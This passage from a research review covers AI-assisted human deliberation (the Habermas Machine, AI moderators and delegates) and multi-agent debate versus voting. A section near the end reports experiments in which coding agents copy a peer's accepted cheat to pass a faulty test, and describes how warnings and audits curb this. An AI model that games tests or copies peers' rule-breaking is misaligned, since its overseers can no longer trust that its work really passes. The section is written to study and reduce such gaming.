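Luskin's team considers deliberation successful if it moves people closer to the opinion they would each hold with unlimited information and time to think. They acknowledge that nobody can observe that ideal opinion, so the lack of polarization removes one reason to distrust deliberation but doesn't show that people got closer to the ideal. *DeliberationBench* (2026) has the same limitation because it uses deliberative polls as a standard for judging how chatbots influence people's views.

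Expert opinion is the closest thing to an outside check in these experiments. Tanzanian participants moved towards selling gas abroad, which the economists consulted by the researchers thought would benefit the country. But they still rejected the International Monetary Fund's traditional advice to save most of the money, and they turned against cash payments, which some economists recommend and Tanzanian officials opposed. Whether the participants showed good judgement therefore depends on which experts one trusts.

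A shared briefing adds a risk that a larger sample can't remove. If the briefing overstates the cost of a policy, all 500 participants may make the same mistake in their final answers. Estimize had the same problem when its forecasters all looked at the same public number. Checks by opposing experts should catch one-sided claims but may miss an error that both sides believe.

Fishkin and colleagues recommend the method mainly for clarifying what the public wants, rather than for finding the truth. They note that other theorists defend deliberation because they think it leads to better answers. None of these studies tested that claim by scoring participants on questions whose answers nobody yet knew. Organisers could do so by adding a few forecasting questions to both surveys, such as what will happen to employment in states that raise their minimum wage, and checking whether the answers given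 after deliberation are more accurate.

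## AI mediators in human deliberation

A deliberative poll needs trained moderators and takes each participant most of a weekend. AI developers hope to reduce both the staff and the time required. Software can now run a group's discussion or draft a statement for the group to agree on, and some developers want AI agents to take part in people's place.

### The Habermas Machine

The best-known AI mediator is Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine. Its name comes from Jürgen Habermas, a philosopher who proposed that rational people deliberating under ideal conditions would reach agreement. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, tested it with 5,734 people in the UK. A group usually had five members and spent about 15 minutes on each question:

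1. Each person privately wrote an opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. They had five minutes and wrote 65 words on average.
2. A language model read all the opinions and drafted 16 candidate group statements.
3. A second model predicted how each person would rank the 16, based on what that person had written. The software combined these predictions to pick a winner, and repeated the process to get several statements.
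4. The participants ranked those statements themselves, which gave the group's first choice.
5. Each person privately wrote a critique of that statement. The system drafted revised versions, and the group ranked those too.
6. Everyone chose between the original winner and the revised one.

The Schulze method combines both the predicted rankings and the real ones by comparing statements two at a time. A statement that beats every other one wins. If the majorities form a cycle, their sizes decide the winner. Suppose nine people prefer statement A to B by 7 to 2, B to C by 6 to 3, and C to A by 5 to 4. C's majority over A is the narrowest, so the method overrides it and A wins. The method also stops near-identical statements from splitting the vote, which is useful when one model has written all 16.

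Everyone writes before seeing anything from the others, so nobody gains by answering first. The simulated election in step 3 works only by selecting among statements. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) reports that the election contributed more than any other component to how strongly people endorsed the statements.

### Approval, agreement and minority views

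To compare the machine with human mediators, the researchers formed 75 groups of six and randomly chose one member of each as mediator. They trained the mediators to write group statements and paid them a bonus for each statement the group preferred. Participants preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time and the human mediator's 44%.

These mediators were amateurs, and this experiment had no critique stage, so it compares only first drafts. The machine's statements were longer (126 words on average, compared with 105), and length raised people's ratings, but people still endorsed the machine's statements more strongly after adjusting for length. A separate panel of 155 people rated the machine's statements clearer and more informative, but their ratings did not differ significantly on whether the statements summarized the opinions fairly or included the minority's view.

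In the main experiments, participants chose the revised statement over the original 64% to 68% of the time. They might have preferred it only because they had just put work into it. Tessler and colleagues therefore had another 245 people write critiques and then rank statements from two versions of the system, only one of which had received the critiques. People ranked the statements that used their critiques higher, even after the researchers adjusted for length. Since everyone had made the same effort, the content of the critiques must have improved the statements.

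The groups also became less divided. The researchers measured

group agreement = | % who agree with a position − % who disagree |

so a group split four to one scores 60. The score rose by about eight points on average. In one set of groups, the share that were unanimous went from 22.8% to 38.6%.

Agreement didn't change among 372 people who rated one another's opinions instead of group statements. Those people also skipped the critique stage, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of having a mediator. But groups in the human-mediator experiment skipped the critique stage too, and in an exploratory analysis they converged on questions where the human's statement won. This suggests that much of the effect comes from having a good shared statement, whoever writes it.

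In groups that disagreed, the minority made up 29% of members on average. In a text analysis, minority opinions had a weight of 0.29 in the first statements and 0.36 in those revised after critiques, so the critiques moved the wording towards the minority. People's own opinions tended to move towards the majority, which grew in 29% to 32% of discussions, while the minority grew in 20% to 26%.

Agreement also rose in a virtual citizens' assembly of 200 people chosen to resemble the UK population, who met for an hour a week over three weeks. Support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39% to 51%, while opinion on Brexit didn't change. The assembly had no expert testimony or fact-finding stage.

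### AI moderators

A moderator manages the conversation and leaves the conclusions to the participants. In *Technology-Supported Moderation in Online Deliberation*, Gelauff, Goel and Sakshuwong (2026) describe a platform they developed at Stanford for deliberative polls. More than 30,000 people used it between 2018 and 2025, usually talking by video in groups of 8 to 15. The software runs a queue of speakers, cuts off long speeches and privately encourages quiet members to talk, sometimes by suggesting an argument from the agenda that the group has neglected. It doesn't summarize, correct false statements or push for agreement.

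A queue favors people who press the button quickly. The developers also tried a weighted queue that spread speaking turns slightly more evenly, but people in early tests preferred the simpler queue because they could see how it worked.

Gelauff and colleagues cite a Finnish trial that randomly assigned people to deliberate in person with a human moderator, by ordinary video call with a human moderator, or on the platform without one. Opinions shifted by similar amounts in all three groups. Only 266 people used the platform in that trial, so it could have missed a modest difference. A similar trial in Nepal, using audio only, mostly supported the result.

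Language models can also join the conversation. In *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation*, Parisi, Thain and colleagues (2026) had groups of three divide real donations among charities after five-minute text chats. In the larger of their two experiments, 675 people each took part in one chat without a facilitator, one with an AI that summarized the discussion, and one with an AI that intervened when, for example, people agreed without giving reasons.

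Neither facilitator significantly increased agreement. Agreement had little room to rise, since the median group scored about 91 out of 100 after its first discussion. The researchers had also told participants that groups in closer agreement would have more say over the donations, which gave them a reason to agree even without a facilitator.

Participants preferred the chats with a facilitator, often because they felt more people were included. Yet speaking turns were no more evenly spread, and groups sent slightly fewer messages (14 per chat, compared with 15). The facilitators also affected how groups divided the money. Compared with chats without a facilitator, groups gave the Global Fund for Women 5.5 percentage points less with the AI that asked for reasons and 3.8 points less with the one that summarized. The transcripts suggest an exposure effect, in which a supposedly neutral facilitator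 made one member's unusual proposal more prominent by restating it. The analysis of individual charities was exploratory, so it needs repeating.

AI moderators have done better at bringing out information. *Bringing Everyone to the Table* (2025) studied groups whose members held different facts. Groups with an AI facilitator shared 2.9 more facts on average than groups without one. Human facilitators added only 0.4 and a single message to the group added 1.3, but neither effect was statistically significant. In two randomized trials, *LLM-Based Bot Broadens the Range of Arguments in Online Discussions* (2025) tested a bot in ten-minute group chats about AI in healthcare, where it raised points the group had not considered. The bot widened the range of arguments even when it was labeled as an AI.

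### Chatbot conversations and deliberative polls

A chatbot could also replace the other participants. *DeliberationBench* tested how far this reproduces the effects of a deliberative poll. The study assigned 4,088 Americans to one of six chatbots and one of 12 topics. The topics covered 65 proposals from four earlier polls. Three-quarters of the participants discussed their topic for about ten minutes, and the rest talked to the chatbot about travel.

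Support for the proposals tended to move in the same direction after the chats as it had in the polls. People who had talked about travel showed no sign of this pattern. However, the polls had narrowed the average gap between Democrats and Republicans by 0.31 points on a scale from 0 to 10, while the chats left it about the same (+0.03). The researchers suspect this is because chatbots tell people what they want to hear more than political opponents do, but they didn't test this explanation.

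If a chatbot and a balanced briefing move average opinion in the same direction, that is also limited evidence that people reflected. Both may present many of the same mainstream arguments, which could have this effect however hard people think about them.

How much participants liked a chatbot had little relation to how much it influenced them. They rated GPT-5 well below the other five models on most measures, yet all six changed opinions by similar amounts.

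### AI delegates

An AI delegate takes part in a discussion on behalf of someone who is absent. *HABERMOLT* (Low, Duys et al., 2026) describes a public website built for this purpose. An agent interviews its user and keeps notes on their views. At intervals the user sets, it checks the open discussions and joins those where its notes seem sufficient. It writes an opinion in the user's name, ranks the candidate group statements and sometimes adds one of its own. The Schulze method then picks the winning statement.

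Discussions have no rounds, so new statements can arrive at any time. The software places each one in the middle of every agent's ranking until the agent reconsiders it. This keeps late statements from starting at the bottom, as late comments often do on a forum. Users can edit or withdraw anything their agent has written. A weekly email shows them the recent action by their agent that a language model picked as most likely to misrepresent them.

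The site had collected 2,404 opinions from 159 agents across 140 discussions when Low and colleagues analysed it. They measured how similar the opinions within each discussion were, on a scale where identical texts score 1.

| How the agent produced the opinion | Average similarity | Number of opinions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| From its notes, without the user | 0.745 | 766 |
| Same, but the user ran the agent on outside software | 0.747 | 107 |
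| After interviewing the user on the topic | 0.649 | 33 |

In one discussion, 36 of the 54 opinions that agents wrote without the user began with the same words, "Technical safety governance is". Longer notes didn't make the opinions more distinctive. The agents seem to have filled gaps in their notes with the underlying model's usual answer. If so, a thousand agents could appear to agree when they are mostly repeating one model's view.

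The interview figure comes from only 33 opinions, and people who sit through an interview may already hold more distinctive views. Similarity is also an indirect measure of faithfulness, since an unusual opinion can still misrepresent what the user thinks. A more direct test would have users write their own opinions first and then compare them with their agents' versions.

### What people lose when AI shortens the work

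These systems save participants different amounts of effort. On Stanford's platform, people still listen and argue. Users of the Habermas Machine write, rank and criticize, but never talk to one another. A Habermolt user may not know that a discussion took place. If people change their minds by reading, answering and revising, a good summary could produce agreement without much reflection.

Some of the Habermas Machine's survey results fit this worry. Participants reported no change in their view in 60.3% of discussions, but in 66.6% they said that the final group statement expressed their current view better than the opinion they had originally written. Both must have been true in at least a quarter of discussions, so people often preferred the group's words to their own without feeling that they had changed their minds. The survey doesn't show whether the statement put their existing view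 better or they deferred to a fluent paragraph.

Other evidence suggests that a longer process isn't always better. In Tessler's experiment, reading one another's opinions did not increase agreement among participants, and ten minutes with a chatbot moved average opinion in roughly the same directions as a deliberative poll. Most of the shifts in policy opinion at America in One Room, which lasted a whole weekend, had faded ten months later. The Habermas Machine's effect on agreement might fade too; the researchers measured it immediately after the session.

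Participants also have less personal contact in short or remote formats. Gelauff and colleagues say they have not been able to reproduce the understanding that develops over coffee and shared meals. *Computation and Deliberation*, published in Communications of the ACM as a response to the Habermas Machine, argues that AI should strengthen the human and relational side of deliberation. Tessler and colleagues (2026) accept that digital mediation may build less trust and empathy. They argue that a decision usually affects far more people than can fit in a room, so the loss to those who attend has to be weighed against the gain from including others.

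That gain depends on people agreeing to take part. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (Sharoff, 2026) describes a study of 1,850 Germans who were less willing to join a deliberation if AI would facilitate it. They were judging the idea without having seen a system at work, whereas Parisi's participants had just used one and liked it.

### The dispute over consensus

The Habermas Machine's developers trained it to write statements that people endorse. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (Zaghouani, 2026) reviews several critics who think this is the wrong goal. Volpe argues that the goal rests on a misreading of Habermas, who did not think that deliberation should be organized to produce consensus. Palomo Hernández points out that choosing what to maximize and how to combine opinions already involves a view of what deliberation is for. Palomo Hernández and Oleart also argue that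 such systems treat political conflict as a technical problem. The critics all worry that people can endorse a statement without being able to trace or challenge how the system used what they wrote.

The developers cite three practical advantages. The machine drafts a statement in seconds, while human mediators took several minutes. Each participant has equal weight in the simulated election. A language model can also process thousands of opinions, which no human mediator could do. Fishkin has argued that equality, mass participation and thoughtful discussion are hard to achieve together, and Tessler and colleagues hope that AI can make this easier.

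They also use "common ground" in a weaker sense than the critics suppose, to mean what people accept for the purposes of discussion. A statement can record that the group agrees on one point and disagrees on another, which answers part of the objection. But the system still selects for endorsement, so a plain description of a bitter disagreement will survive only if people on both sides approve of it.

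The claims about fairness and scale are less secure than the claim about speed. Equal votes are fair only if the model predicts everyone's preferences equally well, and it may do worse for people who write in non-standard English. The experiments used groups of no more than five. For a thousand residents, Tessler and colleagues suggest forming 100 tables of ten, finding common ground at each, and then combining the tables' statements in two further stages. A view that 10% of residents hold would have about one supporter per table. If most tables left it out, it would never reach the later stages. People could also exaggerate their opinions to pull the statement towards them, which is more likely when a real decision is at stake.

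A further worry is that a system seeking broad approval will write vague statements. Dong, Thorburn and colleagues (2026), in *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text*, tested this on Habermas Machine statements about eight topics. They had a language model play people with different viewpoints and judge whether each statement permitted various specific actions. For each action, they calculated

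disagreement = 4x(1 − x)

where x is the average judgement that the statement permits the action. An even split scores 1 and a 90–10 split scores 0.36. A statement's ambiguity is its average score over all the actions.

More ambiguous statements received fewer "strongly agree" ratings and more lukewarm or neutral ones, and they didn't win over opponents. Vagueness therefore doesn't seem to be an easy way to win approval, at least in small groups. The finding is a correlation and depends on simulated judges, whose scores correlated at only 0.48 with those of real people in a separate test. Habermolt provides some evidence to the contrary. When Low and colleagues compared ten ways of producing a group statement, two language-model judges rated none of them best at both representing the agents' views and giving policymakers something specific to act on.

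People can endorse a clear statement that is false, because endorsement measures whether they find it acceptable, not whether it is accurate. The Habermas Machine doesn't check facts, so if all five members of a group believe the same false statistic, it may include that statistic in a statement they all approve. Tessler and colleagues say the system should be part of a larger process, and note that citizens' assemblies use expert testimony to deal with this problem.

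Zaghouani proposes changing what the system maximizes:

score = α × endorsement + β × coverage + γ × diversity − δ × erasure

Coverage measures how well a statement reflects each cluster of opinion, diversity does the same for minority clusters, and erasure measures how many important critiques the statement leaves out. Participants' representatives would help set limits on the four weights in advance. To show who influenced a sentence, the software would remove a contribution, regenerate the statement and compare the two versions. People could challenge any clause, and nothing would become final until they ratified it. The design still needs testing and would make the process even longer. It would also need briefings or fact-checkers, since none of the four terms measures accuracy.

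## Rounds of discussion among AI agents

Researchers who study debate among AI models mostly use exam questions with known answers, so they can check whether discussion made the group more accurate. Nobody can check the result of a deliberation about asylum policy this way. Usually, the agents answer alone, then read one another's answers and revise their own for a set number of rounds, and the software takes the most common final answer. The majority vote baseline takes the most common first answer instead. Designers mainly vary who reads whom. In a "decentralized" debate every agent reads all the others, in a "sparse" one each agent reads only a few neighbors, and in a "centralized" one a single agent merges the answers after each round.

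### Why discussion can leave accuracy unchanged

*Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) presents a simple mathematical model of discussion among agents. An agent holds a weight for each possible answer and picks an answer with probability proportional to its weight. When the agent reads a peer's answer, it adds 1 to that answer's weight.

Suppose an agent starts with a weight of 6 on the right answer and 4 on a wrong one, so it answers correctly 60% of the time. It then reads the answers of two peers that are also right 60% of the time.

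| Peers who are right | Chance of this | New weights, right to wrong | Agent's new chance of being right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both | 36% | 8 to 4 | 66.7% |
| One | 48% | 7 to 5 | 58.3% |
| Neither | 16% | 6 to 6 | 50.0% |

Averaged over the three cases, the agent's chance of being right is still 60%. It will do better on some questions and worse on others, but reading its peers gives it no advantage overall.

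This doesn't depend on the particular numbers. If an agent has a weight of a on the right answer out of a total of s, and reads n peers whose average chance of being right is p, then

expected new belief = (a + np) / (s + n)

When the agent is as accurate as its peers, a equals sp and the expression simplifies to p. The same argument applies to each later exchange, so expected accuracy stays the same however many rounds there are. Mathematicians call a quantity that behaves this way a martingale. An agent whose peers are more accurate improves, but those peers get worse by reading its answers. Choi and colleagues extend the result to groups with unequal accuracy and show that a collective measure of the group's belief still stays constant on average.

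Voting, by contrast, raises accuracy. If five independent agents are each right 60% of the time on a yes-or-no question, the majority is right about 68.3% of the time. If all five start with weights of 6 to 4 and read one another's answers once before voting, the model gives 67.5%. The figure falls slightly because agents that have read the same answers are more likely to make the same mistake.

Choi and colleagues then tested five copies of a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, on seven benchmarks. One copy averaged 72.1%, a vote among five averaged 76.9%, and the best form of debate averaged 73.8%, although the debaters wrote three times as many answers as the voters. Nearly all the gap came from simple arithmetic, where the vote got 99% and the debate 76%. On the other six benchmarks, both averaged about 73%. With another small model, Llama 3.1 8B, voting led by about two points even without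 the arithmetic test. These results fit the theory's main claim, that most of the benefit of a group debate comes from having several answers to count.

### What would make discussion useful

In the model, a peer's answer adds the same weight however good or bad the reasoning behind it is. Discussion can do better if a correct argument is easier to recognize than to find. Finding two numbers that multiply to 8,051 takes some work, but an agent that reads "83 × 97" can check it in one step. An agent that doesn't know when a treaty was signed can't check a peer's date this way.

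If a right answer in the earlier example adds 2 to its weight and a wrong one still adds 1, the agent's expected belief rises from 60% to about 63%. If wrong answers are more persuasive and add 2 instead, while right ones add 1, it falls to about 57%. Whether discussion helps therefore depends largely on whether the agents can judge arguments about that kind of question.

The model also leaves out agents that know different things. If one agent has read the contract and another has read the emails, discussion might produce an answer that neither would have reached alone, and that voting therefore couldn't select. Exam questions rarely test this, because every agent sees the same question and copies of one AI model have the same training.

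To see how much a bias towards the truth could add, Choi and colleagues froze any agent's answer once it was correct. Qwen's average accuracy reached 82.9% after five exchanges. This method can't be used in practice because it requires the answer key, and on multiple-choice questions it also preserves lucky guesses. A practical version lets agents keep an answer that matches the previous majority. It averaged about 76.3% after two exchanges, better than plain debate but slightly below the 76.9% from voting without discussion.

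### Tests with equal numbers of answers

A group debate generates many answers, so it can easily beat a single agent that gets one attempt. A fairer test compares the debate with a vote among the same number of independent answers. *Beyond Symmetric Agents* (Ferreira, Liu and Zheng, 2026) ran this test on 23 open models with 0.6 billion to 109 billion parameters. Three copies of a model each answered and then revised twice, for a total of nine answers. The paper compared their final vote with a vote among nine independent answers from the same model.

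| Test | One agent | Group debate | Vote among nine |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Arithmetic | 91.2% | 91.5% | 90.6% |
| Grade-school word problems | 87.9% | 91.2% | 91.0% |
| MMLU (academic questions) | 69.9% | 76.5% | 76.8% |
| Commonsense questions | 72.6% | 78.3% | 80.6% |

Debate beat a single agent by three to seven points on every test except arithmetic, where the models had little room to improve. It never clearly beat the vote, and lost to it on commonsense questions. Debate and the vote generated about the same amount of text, so they used equal compute in the usual sense. But debate processed 3.4 times as many tokens in total and took 1.6 times as long, because the debaters also had to read one another's answers.

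Ferreira and colleagues also found a technical fault that can make debate look worse than it is. Transcripts grow with each round, and a model that reasons at length can run out of room and return an empty answer, which is scored as wrong. In one comparison, rerunning the affected debates with more room reduced debate's deficit from 1.84 points to 0.06. Earlier studies that didn't check for empty answers may have underestimated debate.

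Most of the benefit came from the first exchange. In ten teams that mixed different models, average accuracy rose from 84.6% to 87.2% after one exchange, then stayed level through three more. Across the debates, agents corrected errors in 7.6% of cases and abandoned right answers in 4.0%. Individual accuracy therefore rose, contrary to the simplest version of the martingale model.

Higher accuracy after discussion doesn't prove that the agents recognized better arguments. Suppose five agents are each independently right 60% of the time, and all adopt the majority's answer. Each is then right 68% of the time, even if none of them understood the others' reasoning. A vote would have produced the same answer without the discussion.

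### Mixed teams

Cases where the initial majority was wrong provide better evidence that discussion can do more than count answers. Ferreira and colleagues found that mixed teams overturned 63.7% of their wrong first-round majorities, compared with 42.9% for teams of identical models. This difference could come partly from a strong model outarguing two weak ones, which can't happen among identical copies.

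Even so, debate among mixed teams didn't beat voting. The researchers formed 80 teams of three different models and compared each debate with a vote among nine independent answers from the same three models. Debate averaged 88.4% and voting 89.4%. For teams of four different models with one appearing twice, debate and voting scored about the same. Debate's clearest gain was 2.8 points on MMLU, when the duplicate was the weakest model.

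A group's accuracy depended mainly on how good its members were. Teams of three strong models averaged 93.7% and teams of three weak ones 75.6%. Mixing models is still worthwhile because they make somewhat different errors, though they share many. Votes from several weak models sometimes beat the best of them by more than ten points. These results don't support adding several rounds of discussion to the votes.

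Giving copies of one model different personalities is a poor substitute for using different models. When Ferreira and colleagues gave agents unusual reasoning personas, such as a Zen master who speaks in riddles, average accuracy in debate fell from 84.4% to 81.9%. Three nearly identical personas lowered accuracy more than three very different ones, so the personas themselves seem to have caused the loss, not disagreement between the agents.

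### Evidence in favor of multi-agent methods

Wunderlich, Kaesberg and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency*, reached a more favorable conclusion. They tested 34 configurations of several methods, mainly with the larger Llama 3.1 70B, on 1,000 questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. A single attempt per question scored 64.3%. At similar estimated running times, the best scores were 68.7% for voting among ten answers and 70.0% for a debate in which four agents wrote two answers each.

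A method called mixture of agents did best, at 71.4%. Several copies of a model propose answers, and a second layer of copies reads all the proposals and writes new ones. After one or more such layers, a final copy writes the answer. Each layer reads only the previous layer's answers, which keeps the prompts from growing as they do in a debate.

The two studies disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Wunderlich and colleagues found that debate did best with two rounds, whereas Ferreira's team fixed the number at three and then found that the last round added nothing. This means a third of the debaters' answers in Ferreira's study were largely wasted, while each extra independent answer could still help the voters. The studies also accounted for computation differently. Wunderlich's team estimated running time from the hardware's theoretical speed, a method under which reading a peer's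 answer takes much less time than writing one. Ferreira's team gave both methods the same number of answers and found that debate took longer in practice.

Chance may also explain some of the difference. Debate's lead was 1.3 points, or 13 questions in 1,000, and each score has a margin of error of about three points. The comparison also uses the best of many debate configurations, chosen on the same questions used for scoring, which tends to inflate the score of a method with more settings to try. Mixture of agents' 2.7-point lead is harder to dismiss, because voting had stopped improving at around ten answers while mixture of agents was still gaining. This suggests that reading and combining other answers can help on difficult questions, even if prolonged debate doesn't.

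A third comparison suggests that the choice of model matters more than the choice of method. Tian, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Debate with Memory Masking*, compared a debate among three agents, each answering twice, with a vote among six independent answers. With Qwen2.5-7B, debate beat voting on grade-school word problems, 91.8% to 83.6%. With DeepSeek-Math-7B, a model specialized in mathematics, voting beat debate on the same kind of problem, 88.8% to 81.2%. A designer therefore can't rely on old results to choose between the methods for a new model. Voting usually used about half as many tokens.

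None of these accuracy tests used the strongest current models. Ferreira and colleagues chose small ones partly because frontier models already answer nearly all of these benchmark questions correctly, which leaves debate little to improve. Frontier models are still worth testing on harder problems, since a model that is better at spotting a flawed argument might gain more from discussion. Llama 4 Scout, the largest of the 23 models, showed a hint of this. Its debates with varied personas scored 87% on MMLU, compared with 83% for nine-answer votes. But each score comes from only 100 questions, and Ferreira and colleagues call the result an anecdote.

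### More agents or more rounds

Extra rounds of discussion seem to hurt legal reasoning. In *L-MAD*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) gave agents articles of Japanese law and asked whether a statement about a case followed from them. For example, the law lets an adult under guardianship cancel most contracts but not the purchase of daily necessities, so the agents have to account for the exception. With the small model Qwen3-8B, accuracy rose modestly as the group grew from two agents to five, but fell as the discussion went from one round to five. Nguyen and colleagues think that in long discussions the agents criticized valid reasoning and endorsed one another's mistakes.

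Their overall results depended on the model. Averaged over three years of questions, debate followed by a vote scored 89.4% with Qwen3-8B, compared with 83.0% for a vote among three independent answers. With Llama 3.1 8B, debate scored lower than the independent vote, 68.5% compared with 73.1%. For both larger models, Qwen3-30B and Qwen3-32B, requiring the debaters to agree worked better than ending the debate with a vote. With Qwen3-32B, however, a vote among three independent answers did slightly better still, 90.0% compared with 88.6%. This voting baseline was weak because it had only three answers and the researchers used a setting that makes a model give nearly the same answer each time.

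More rounds sometimes help. Tian's team found that Qwen2.5-7B generally improved as debates grew from two rounds to as many as ten, but DeepSeek-Math-7B sometimes got worse. Wunderlich's team saw gains from additional rounds in some tests with a smaller model or a different benchmark, but the best debate score always came at two rounds. Two rounds is therefore a sensible default, and any money left over is usually better spent on more agents.

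### First speakers and isolated agents

Some systems have agents speak in turn instead of writing their first answers at the same time. *When Order Matters* (Xu, Hooi and Qiao, 2026) tested whether this recreates the early-answer advantage. Each team had one strong model and two copies of a weaker one, which spoke in a fixed order for four rounds and then voted. The study tested ten pairings of models, including versions of GPT, Gemini, Llama and Mistral, on about 800 multiple-choice questions.

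In some discussions, the strong and weak models disagreed at the start and the team settled on one of their two answers. In those discussions, it chose the strong model's answer 79.8% of the time when that model spoke first and 58.8% when it spoke last. Accuracy was 68.8% with the strong model first and 66.4% with it last. The models and questions were the same, so the order must have caused the difference. The advantage of speaking first came only from what later agents had read before they answered. Early comments on a forum also benefit from having more time to collect votes and from their position on the page.

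Putting the best agent first is an easy fix if the designer knows which one it is. Designers can also change how readily agents give way. When Xu and colleagues told the strong model, speaking last, to be less agreeable, accuracy rose by 1.6 points. Telling it to be more agreeable lowered accuracy by 5.1 points. But the strong model should still give way sometimes. When the researchers also made the weak models more agreeable, the strong one gained even more influence but accuracy fell by almost a point, probably because the weak models had sometimes been right.

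Order can still matter when agents give their first answers simultaneously, because each prompt must list those answers in some sequence. Xu and colleagues cite earlier work in which answers placed later in the list had more influence. A designer could shuffle the list separately for each agent, so that no answer always benefits from its position.

Agents can also abandon right answers under group pressure, much as Hussain and Nielbo's models did when scripted peers agreed on a wrong one. Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025), in *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, observed this in real debates among GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. Every combination of these models did worse on commonsense questions after debating than in a vote beforehand. The largest drop was on MMLU, where the accuracy of a team of one Llama and two Mistral agents fell from 40% to 28%. On word problems, though, some teams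 improved by three or four points.

Most agents that began with a wrong answer kept it. Among agents that changed their answers, more went from right to wrong than from wrong to right. Ferreira's team later found the reverse in newer models. A correct agent was most likely to abandon its answer when no other agent agreed with it. This is unfortunate because the main reason to hold a discussion instead of a vote is that a lone correct agent might persuade the rest.

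Wynn and colleagues tried to get agents to keep their correct answers by promising a reward. They told each agent that it would receive a payoff of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, and that its goal was to maximize the total. The agents abandoned correct answers about as often as before, and in many cases more often. The promised payoff did not help, which agrees with the experiments on promising models money.

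### Choosing what agents read

If seeing wrong answers causes the damage, the software could remove them before the next round. Tian and colleagues tested two ways of doing so. In the first, the model labels each message as right, wrong or uncertain, and the software hides the ones the model rejects. In the second, the software keeps only the message with the lowest perplexity, meaning the one whose wording was most predictable to the model.

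Keeping the least surprising message (the one with the lowest perplexity) raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on a set of competition problems from 71.2% to 80.2%, but a vote among six independent answers scored 82.0%. The filter mostly recovered accuracy that the debate itself had lost. With Qwen2.5-7B, having the model label the messages raised accuracy by about one point on the competition problems and lowered it by about three on simpler ones. Low perplexity is also a doubtful sign of truth, because a fluent mistake can have it too.

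A different approach keeps the messages that disagree. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Hear Both Sides*, justify it with a formula for how much information a group really contains:

effective number of answers = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

Here N is the number of agents and ρ is the correlation between their errors. Ten agents with a correlation of 0.5 provide only about as much evidence as 1.8 independent agents. Repeating the majority's argument nine times therefore fills the prompt without adding much evidence.

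In their system, another model picks the messages that differ most from one another and from the majority. The agents read those messages unaltered, along with a measure of each author's uncertainty and the result of the last vote. The table gives average accuracy over six benchmarks.

| Model | Plain debate | Majority vote | Debate that keeps disagreement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 52.9% | 49.9% | 55.9% |
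| Qwen2.5-3B | 54.3% | 61.4% | 64.0% |
| Falcon3-7B | 72.2% | 73.3% | 74.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 68.9% | 68.5% | 71.1% |

The method beat both alternatives with all four models, and it beat voting by one to six points. These are the most encouraging results for filtering, but the revisions and the filter took extra computation. Ferreira's results suggest that a vote with more answers could close part of the gap. The same experiments tested filtering by perplexity, which kept the half of the messages that were most predictable to the model. This improved on plain debate with only one of the four models.

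In *Group Perspective Matters*, Wu, Song and colleagues (2026) train the filter, a small program that learns by trial and error which peers each agent should read, based on how similar their answers and reasoning are. Its reward depends on whether the group's final answer is correct, so training requires questions with known answers. They report higher accuracy with far fewer tokens for Qwen3-8B. The incentive applies to the program that runs the discussion and the debating models are unchanged, so the failure of promised payoffs doesn't matter here.

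Expert panels have long used a similar approach, called the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read a summary of the group's answers and then revise their own. Debates among AI models are usually anonymous too. The standard prompt introduces "the solutions to the problem from other agents" without names or track records, but the agents still conform.

*Hear Both Sides* tests something like the Delphi summary by showing agents the previous round's majority answer along with the individual answers. Average accuracy rose by one to three points with the two smallest models and fell by less than a point with the two larger ones. A summary may help a model that has trouble counting the answers in a long transcript, but it also shows each agent which answer it would have to give to agree with the group.

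### When agents copy a cheat

Agents can copy behavior as well as answers. In Vaid's coding experiments, nearly every agent that saw a teammate's accepted cheat broke the rule too. Rejecting the cheat reduced copying but did not stop it. Copying fell from 96% to 68% when the record included a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalized the cheater. In another test, an AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a reviewed cheat also cheated. They could still see in the rejected code how to pass a test that honest work could not.

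Early warnings from honest agents did more to reduce cheating. When the record contained one cheater's unlabeled work and no warning, 61 of 80 agents cheated. One warning in the team chat reduced this to 12, and two warnings reduced it to 2. But once the record labeled the cheat as accepted, 82% of agents cheated despite a warning. The warning's position also mattered, since a note in the record above an honest agent's code had almost no effect.

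The rule-breaking carried over to new work within the same conversation. On a second problem with an empty record, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat broke the rule again, compared with 32% of those that had not. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%. Starting a new conversation therefore seems to remove most of the influence.

Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the latest code of six neighbors, and planted one persistent cheater in each network. On the first problem, the share of agents cheating rose from 11% to 30% over three further rounds, but stayed at 12% when honest agents posted warnings. Agents with a cheating neighbor cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the rest. On the second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated, so the spread depended heavily on the task.

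Most of these experiments, including those on networks, used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. In one experiment, 96% of Luna agents cheated when they could see one accepted cheat, compared with 58% of agents running its sibling GPT-5.6 Terra and none running Claude Opus 5.5. These models are much newer than most of those in the accuracy studies, so susceptibility to peers has not disappeared as models have improved. But the experiments measured rule-breaking on programming problems with one faulty test, and they don't show how often the same models would adopt a peer's wrong answer in a debate.

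Vaid recommends that a system label work as accepted only after it passes hidden tests, and that the team receive warnings before then. Deleting rejected cheats from the shared record might work better than labeling them, because agents could no longer copy them, but Vaid leaves testing this to future research.

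## AI debaters arguing before a judge

A human or AI judge decides the debate, so the result depends on whether that judge can tell a sound argument from a merely persuasive one.

### The rules of a judged debate

Researchers have varied almost every part of the protocol that Irving and colleagues proposed.

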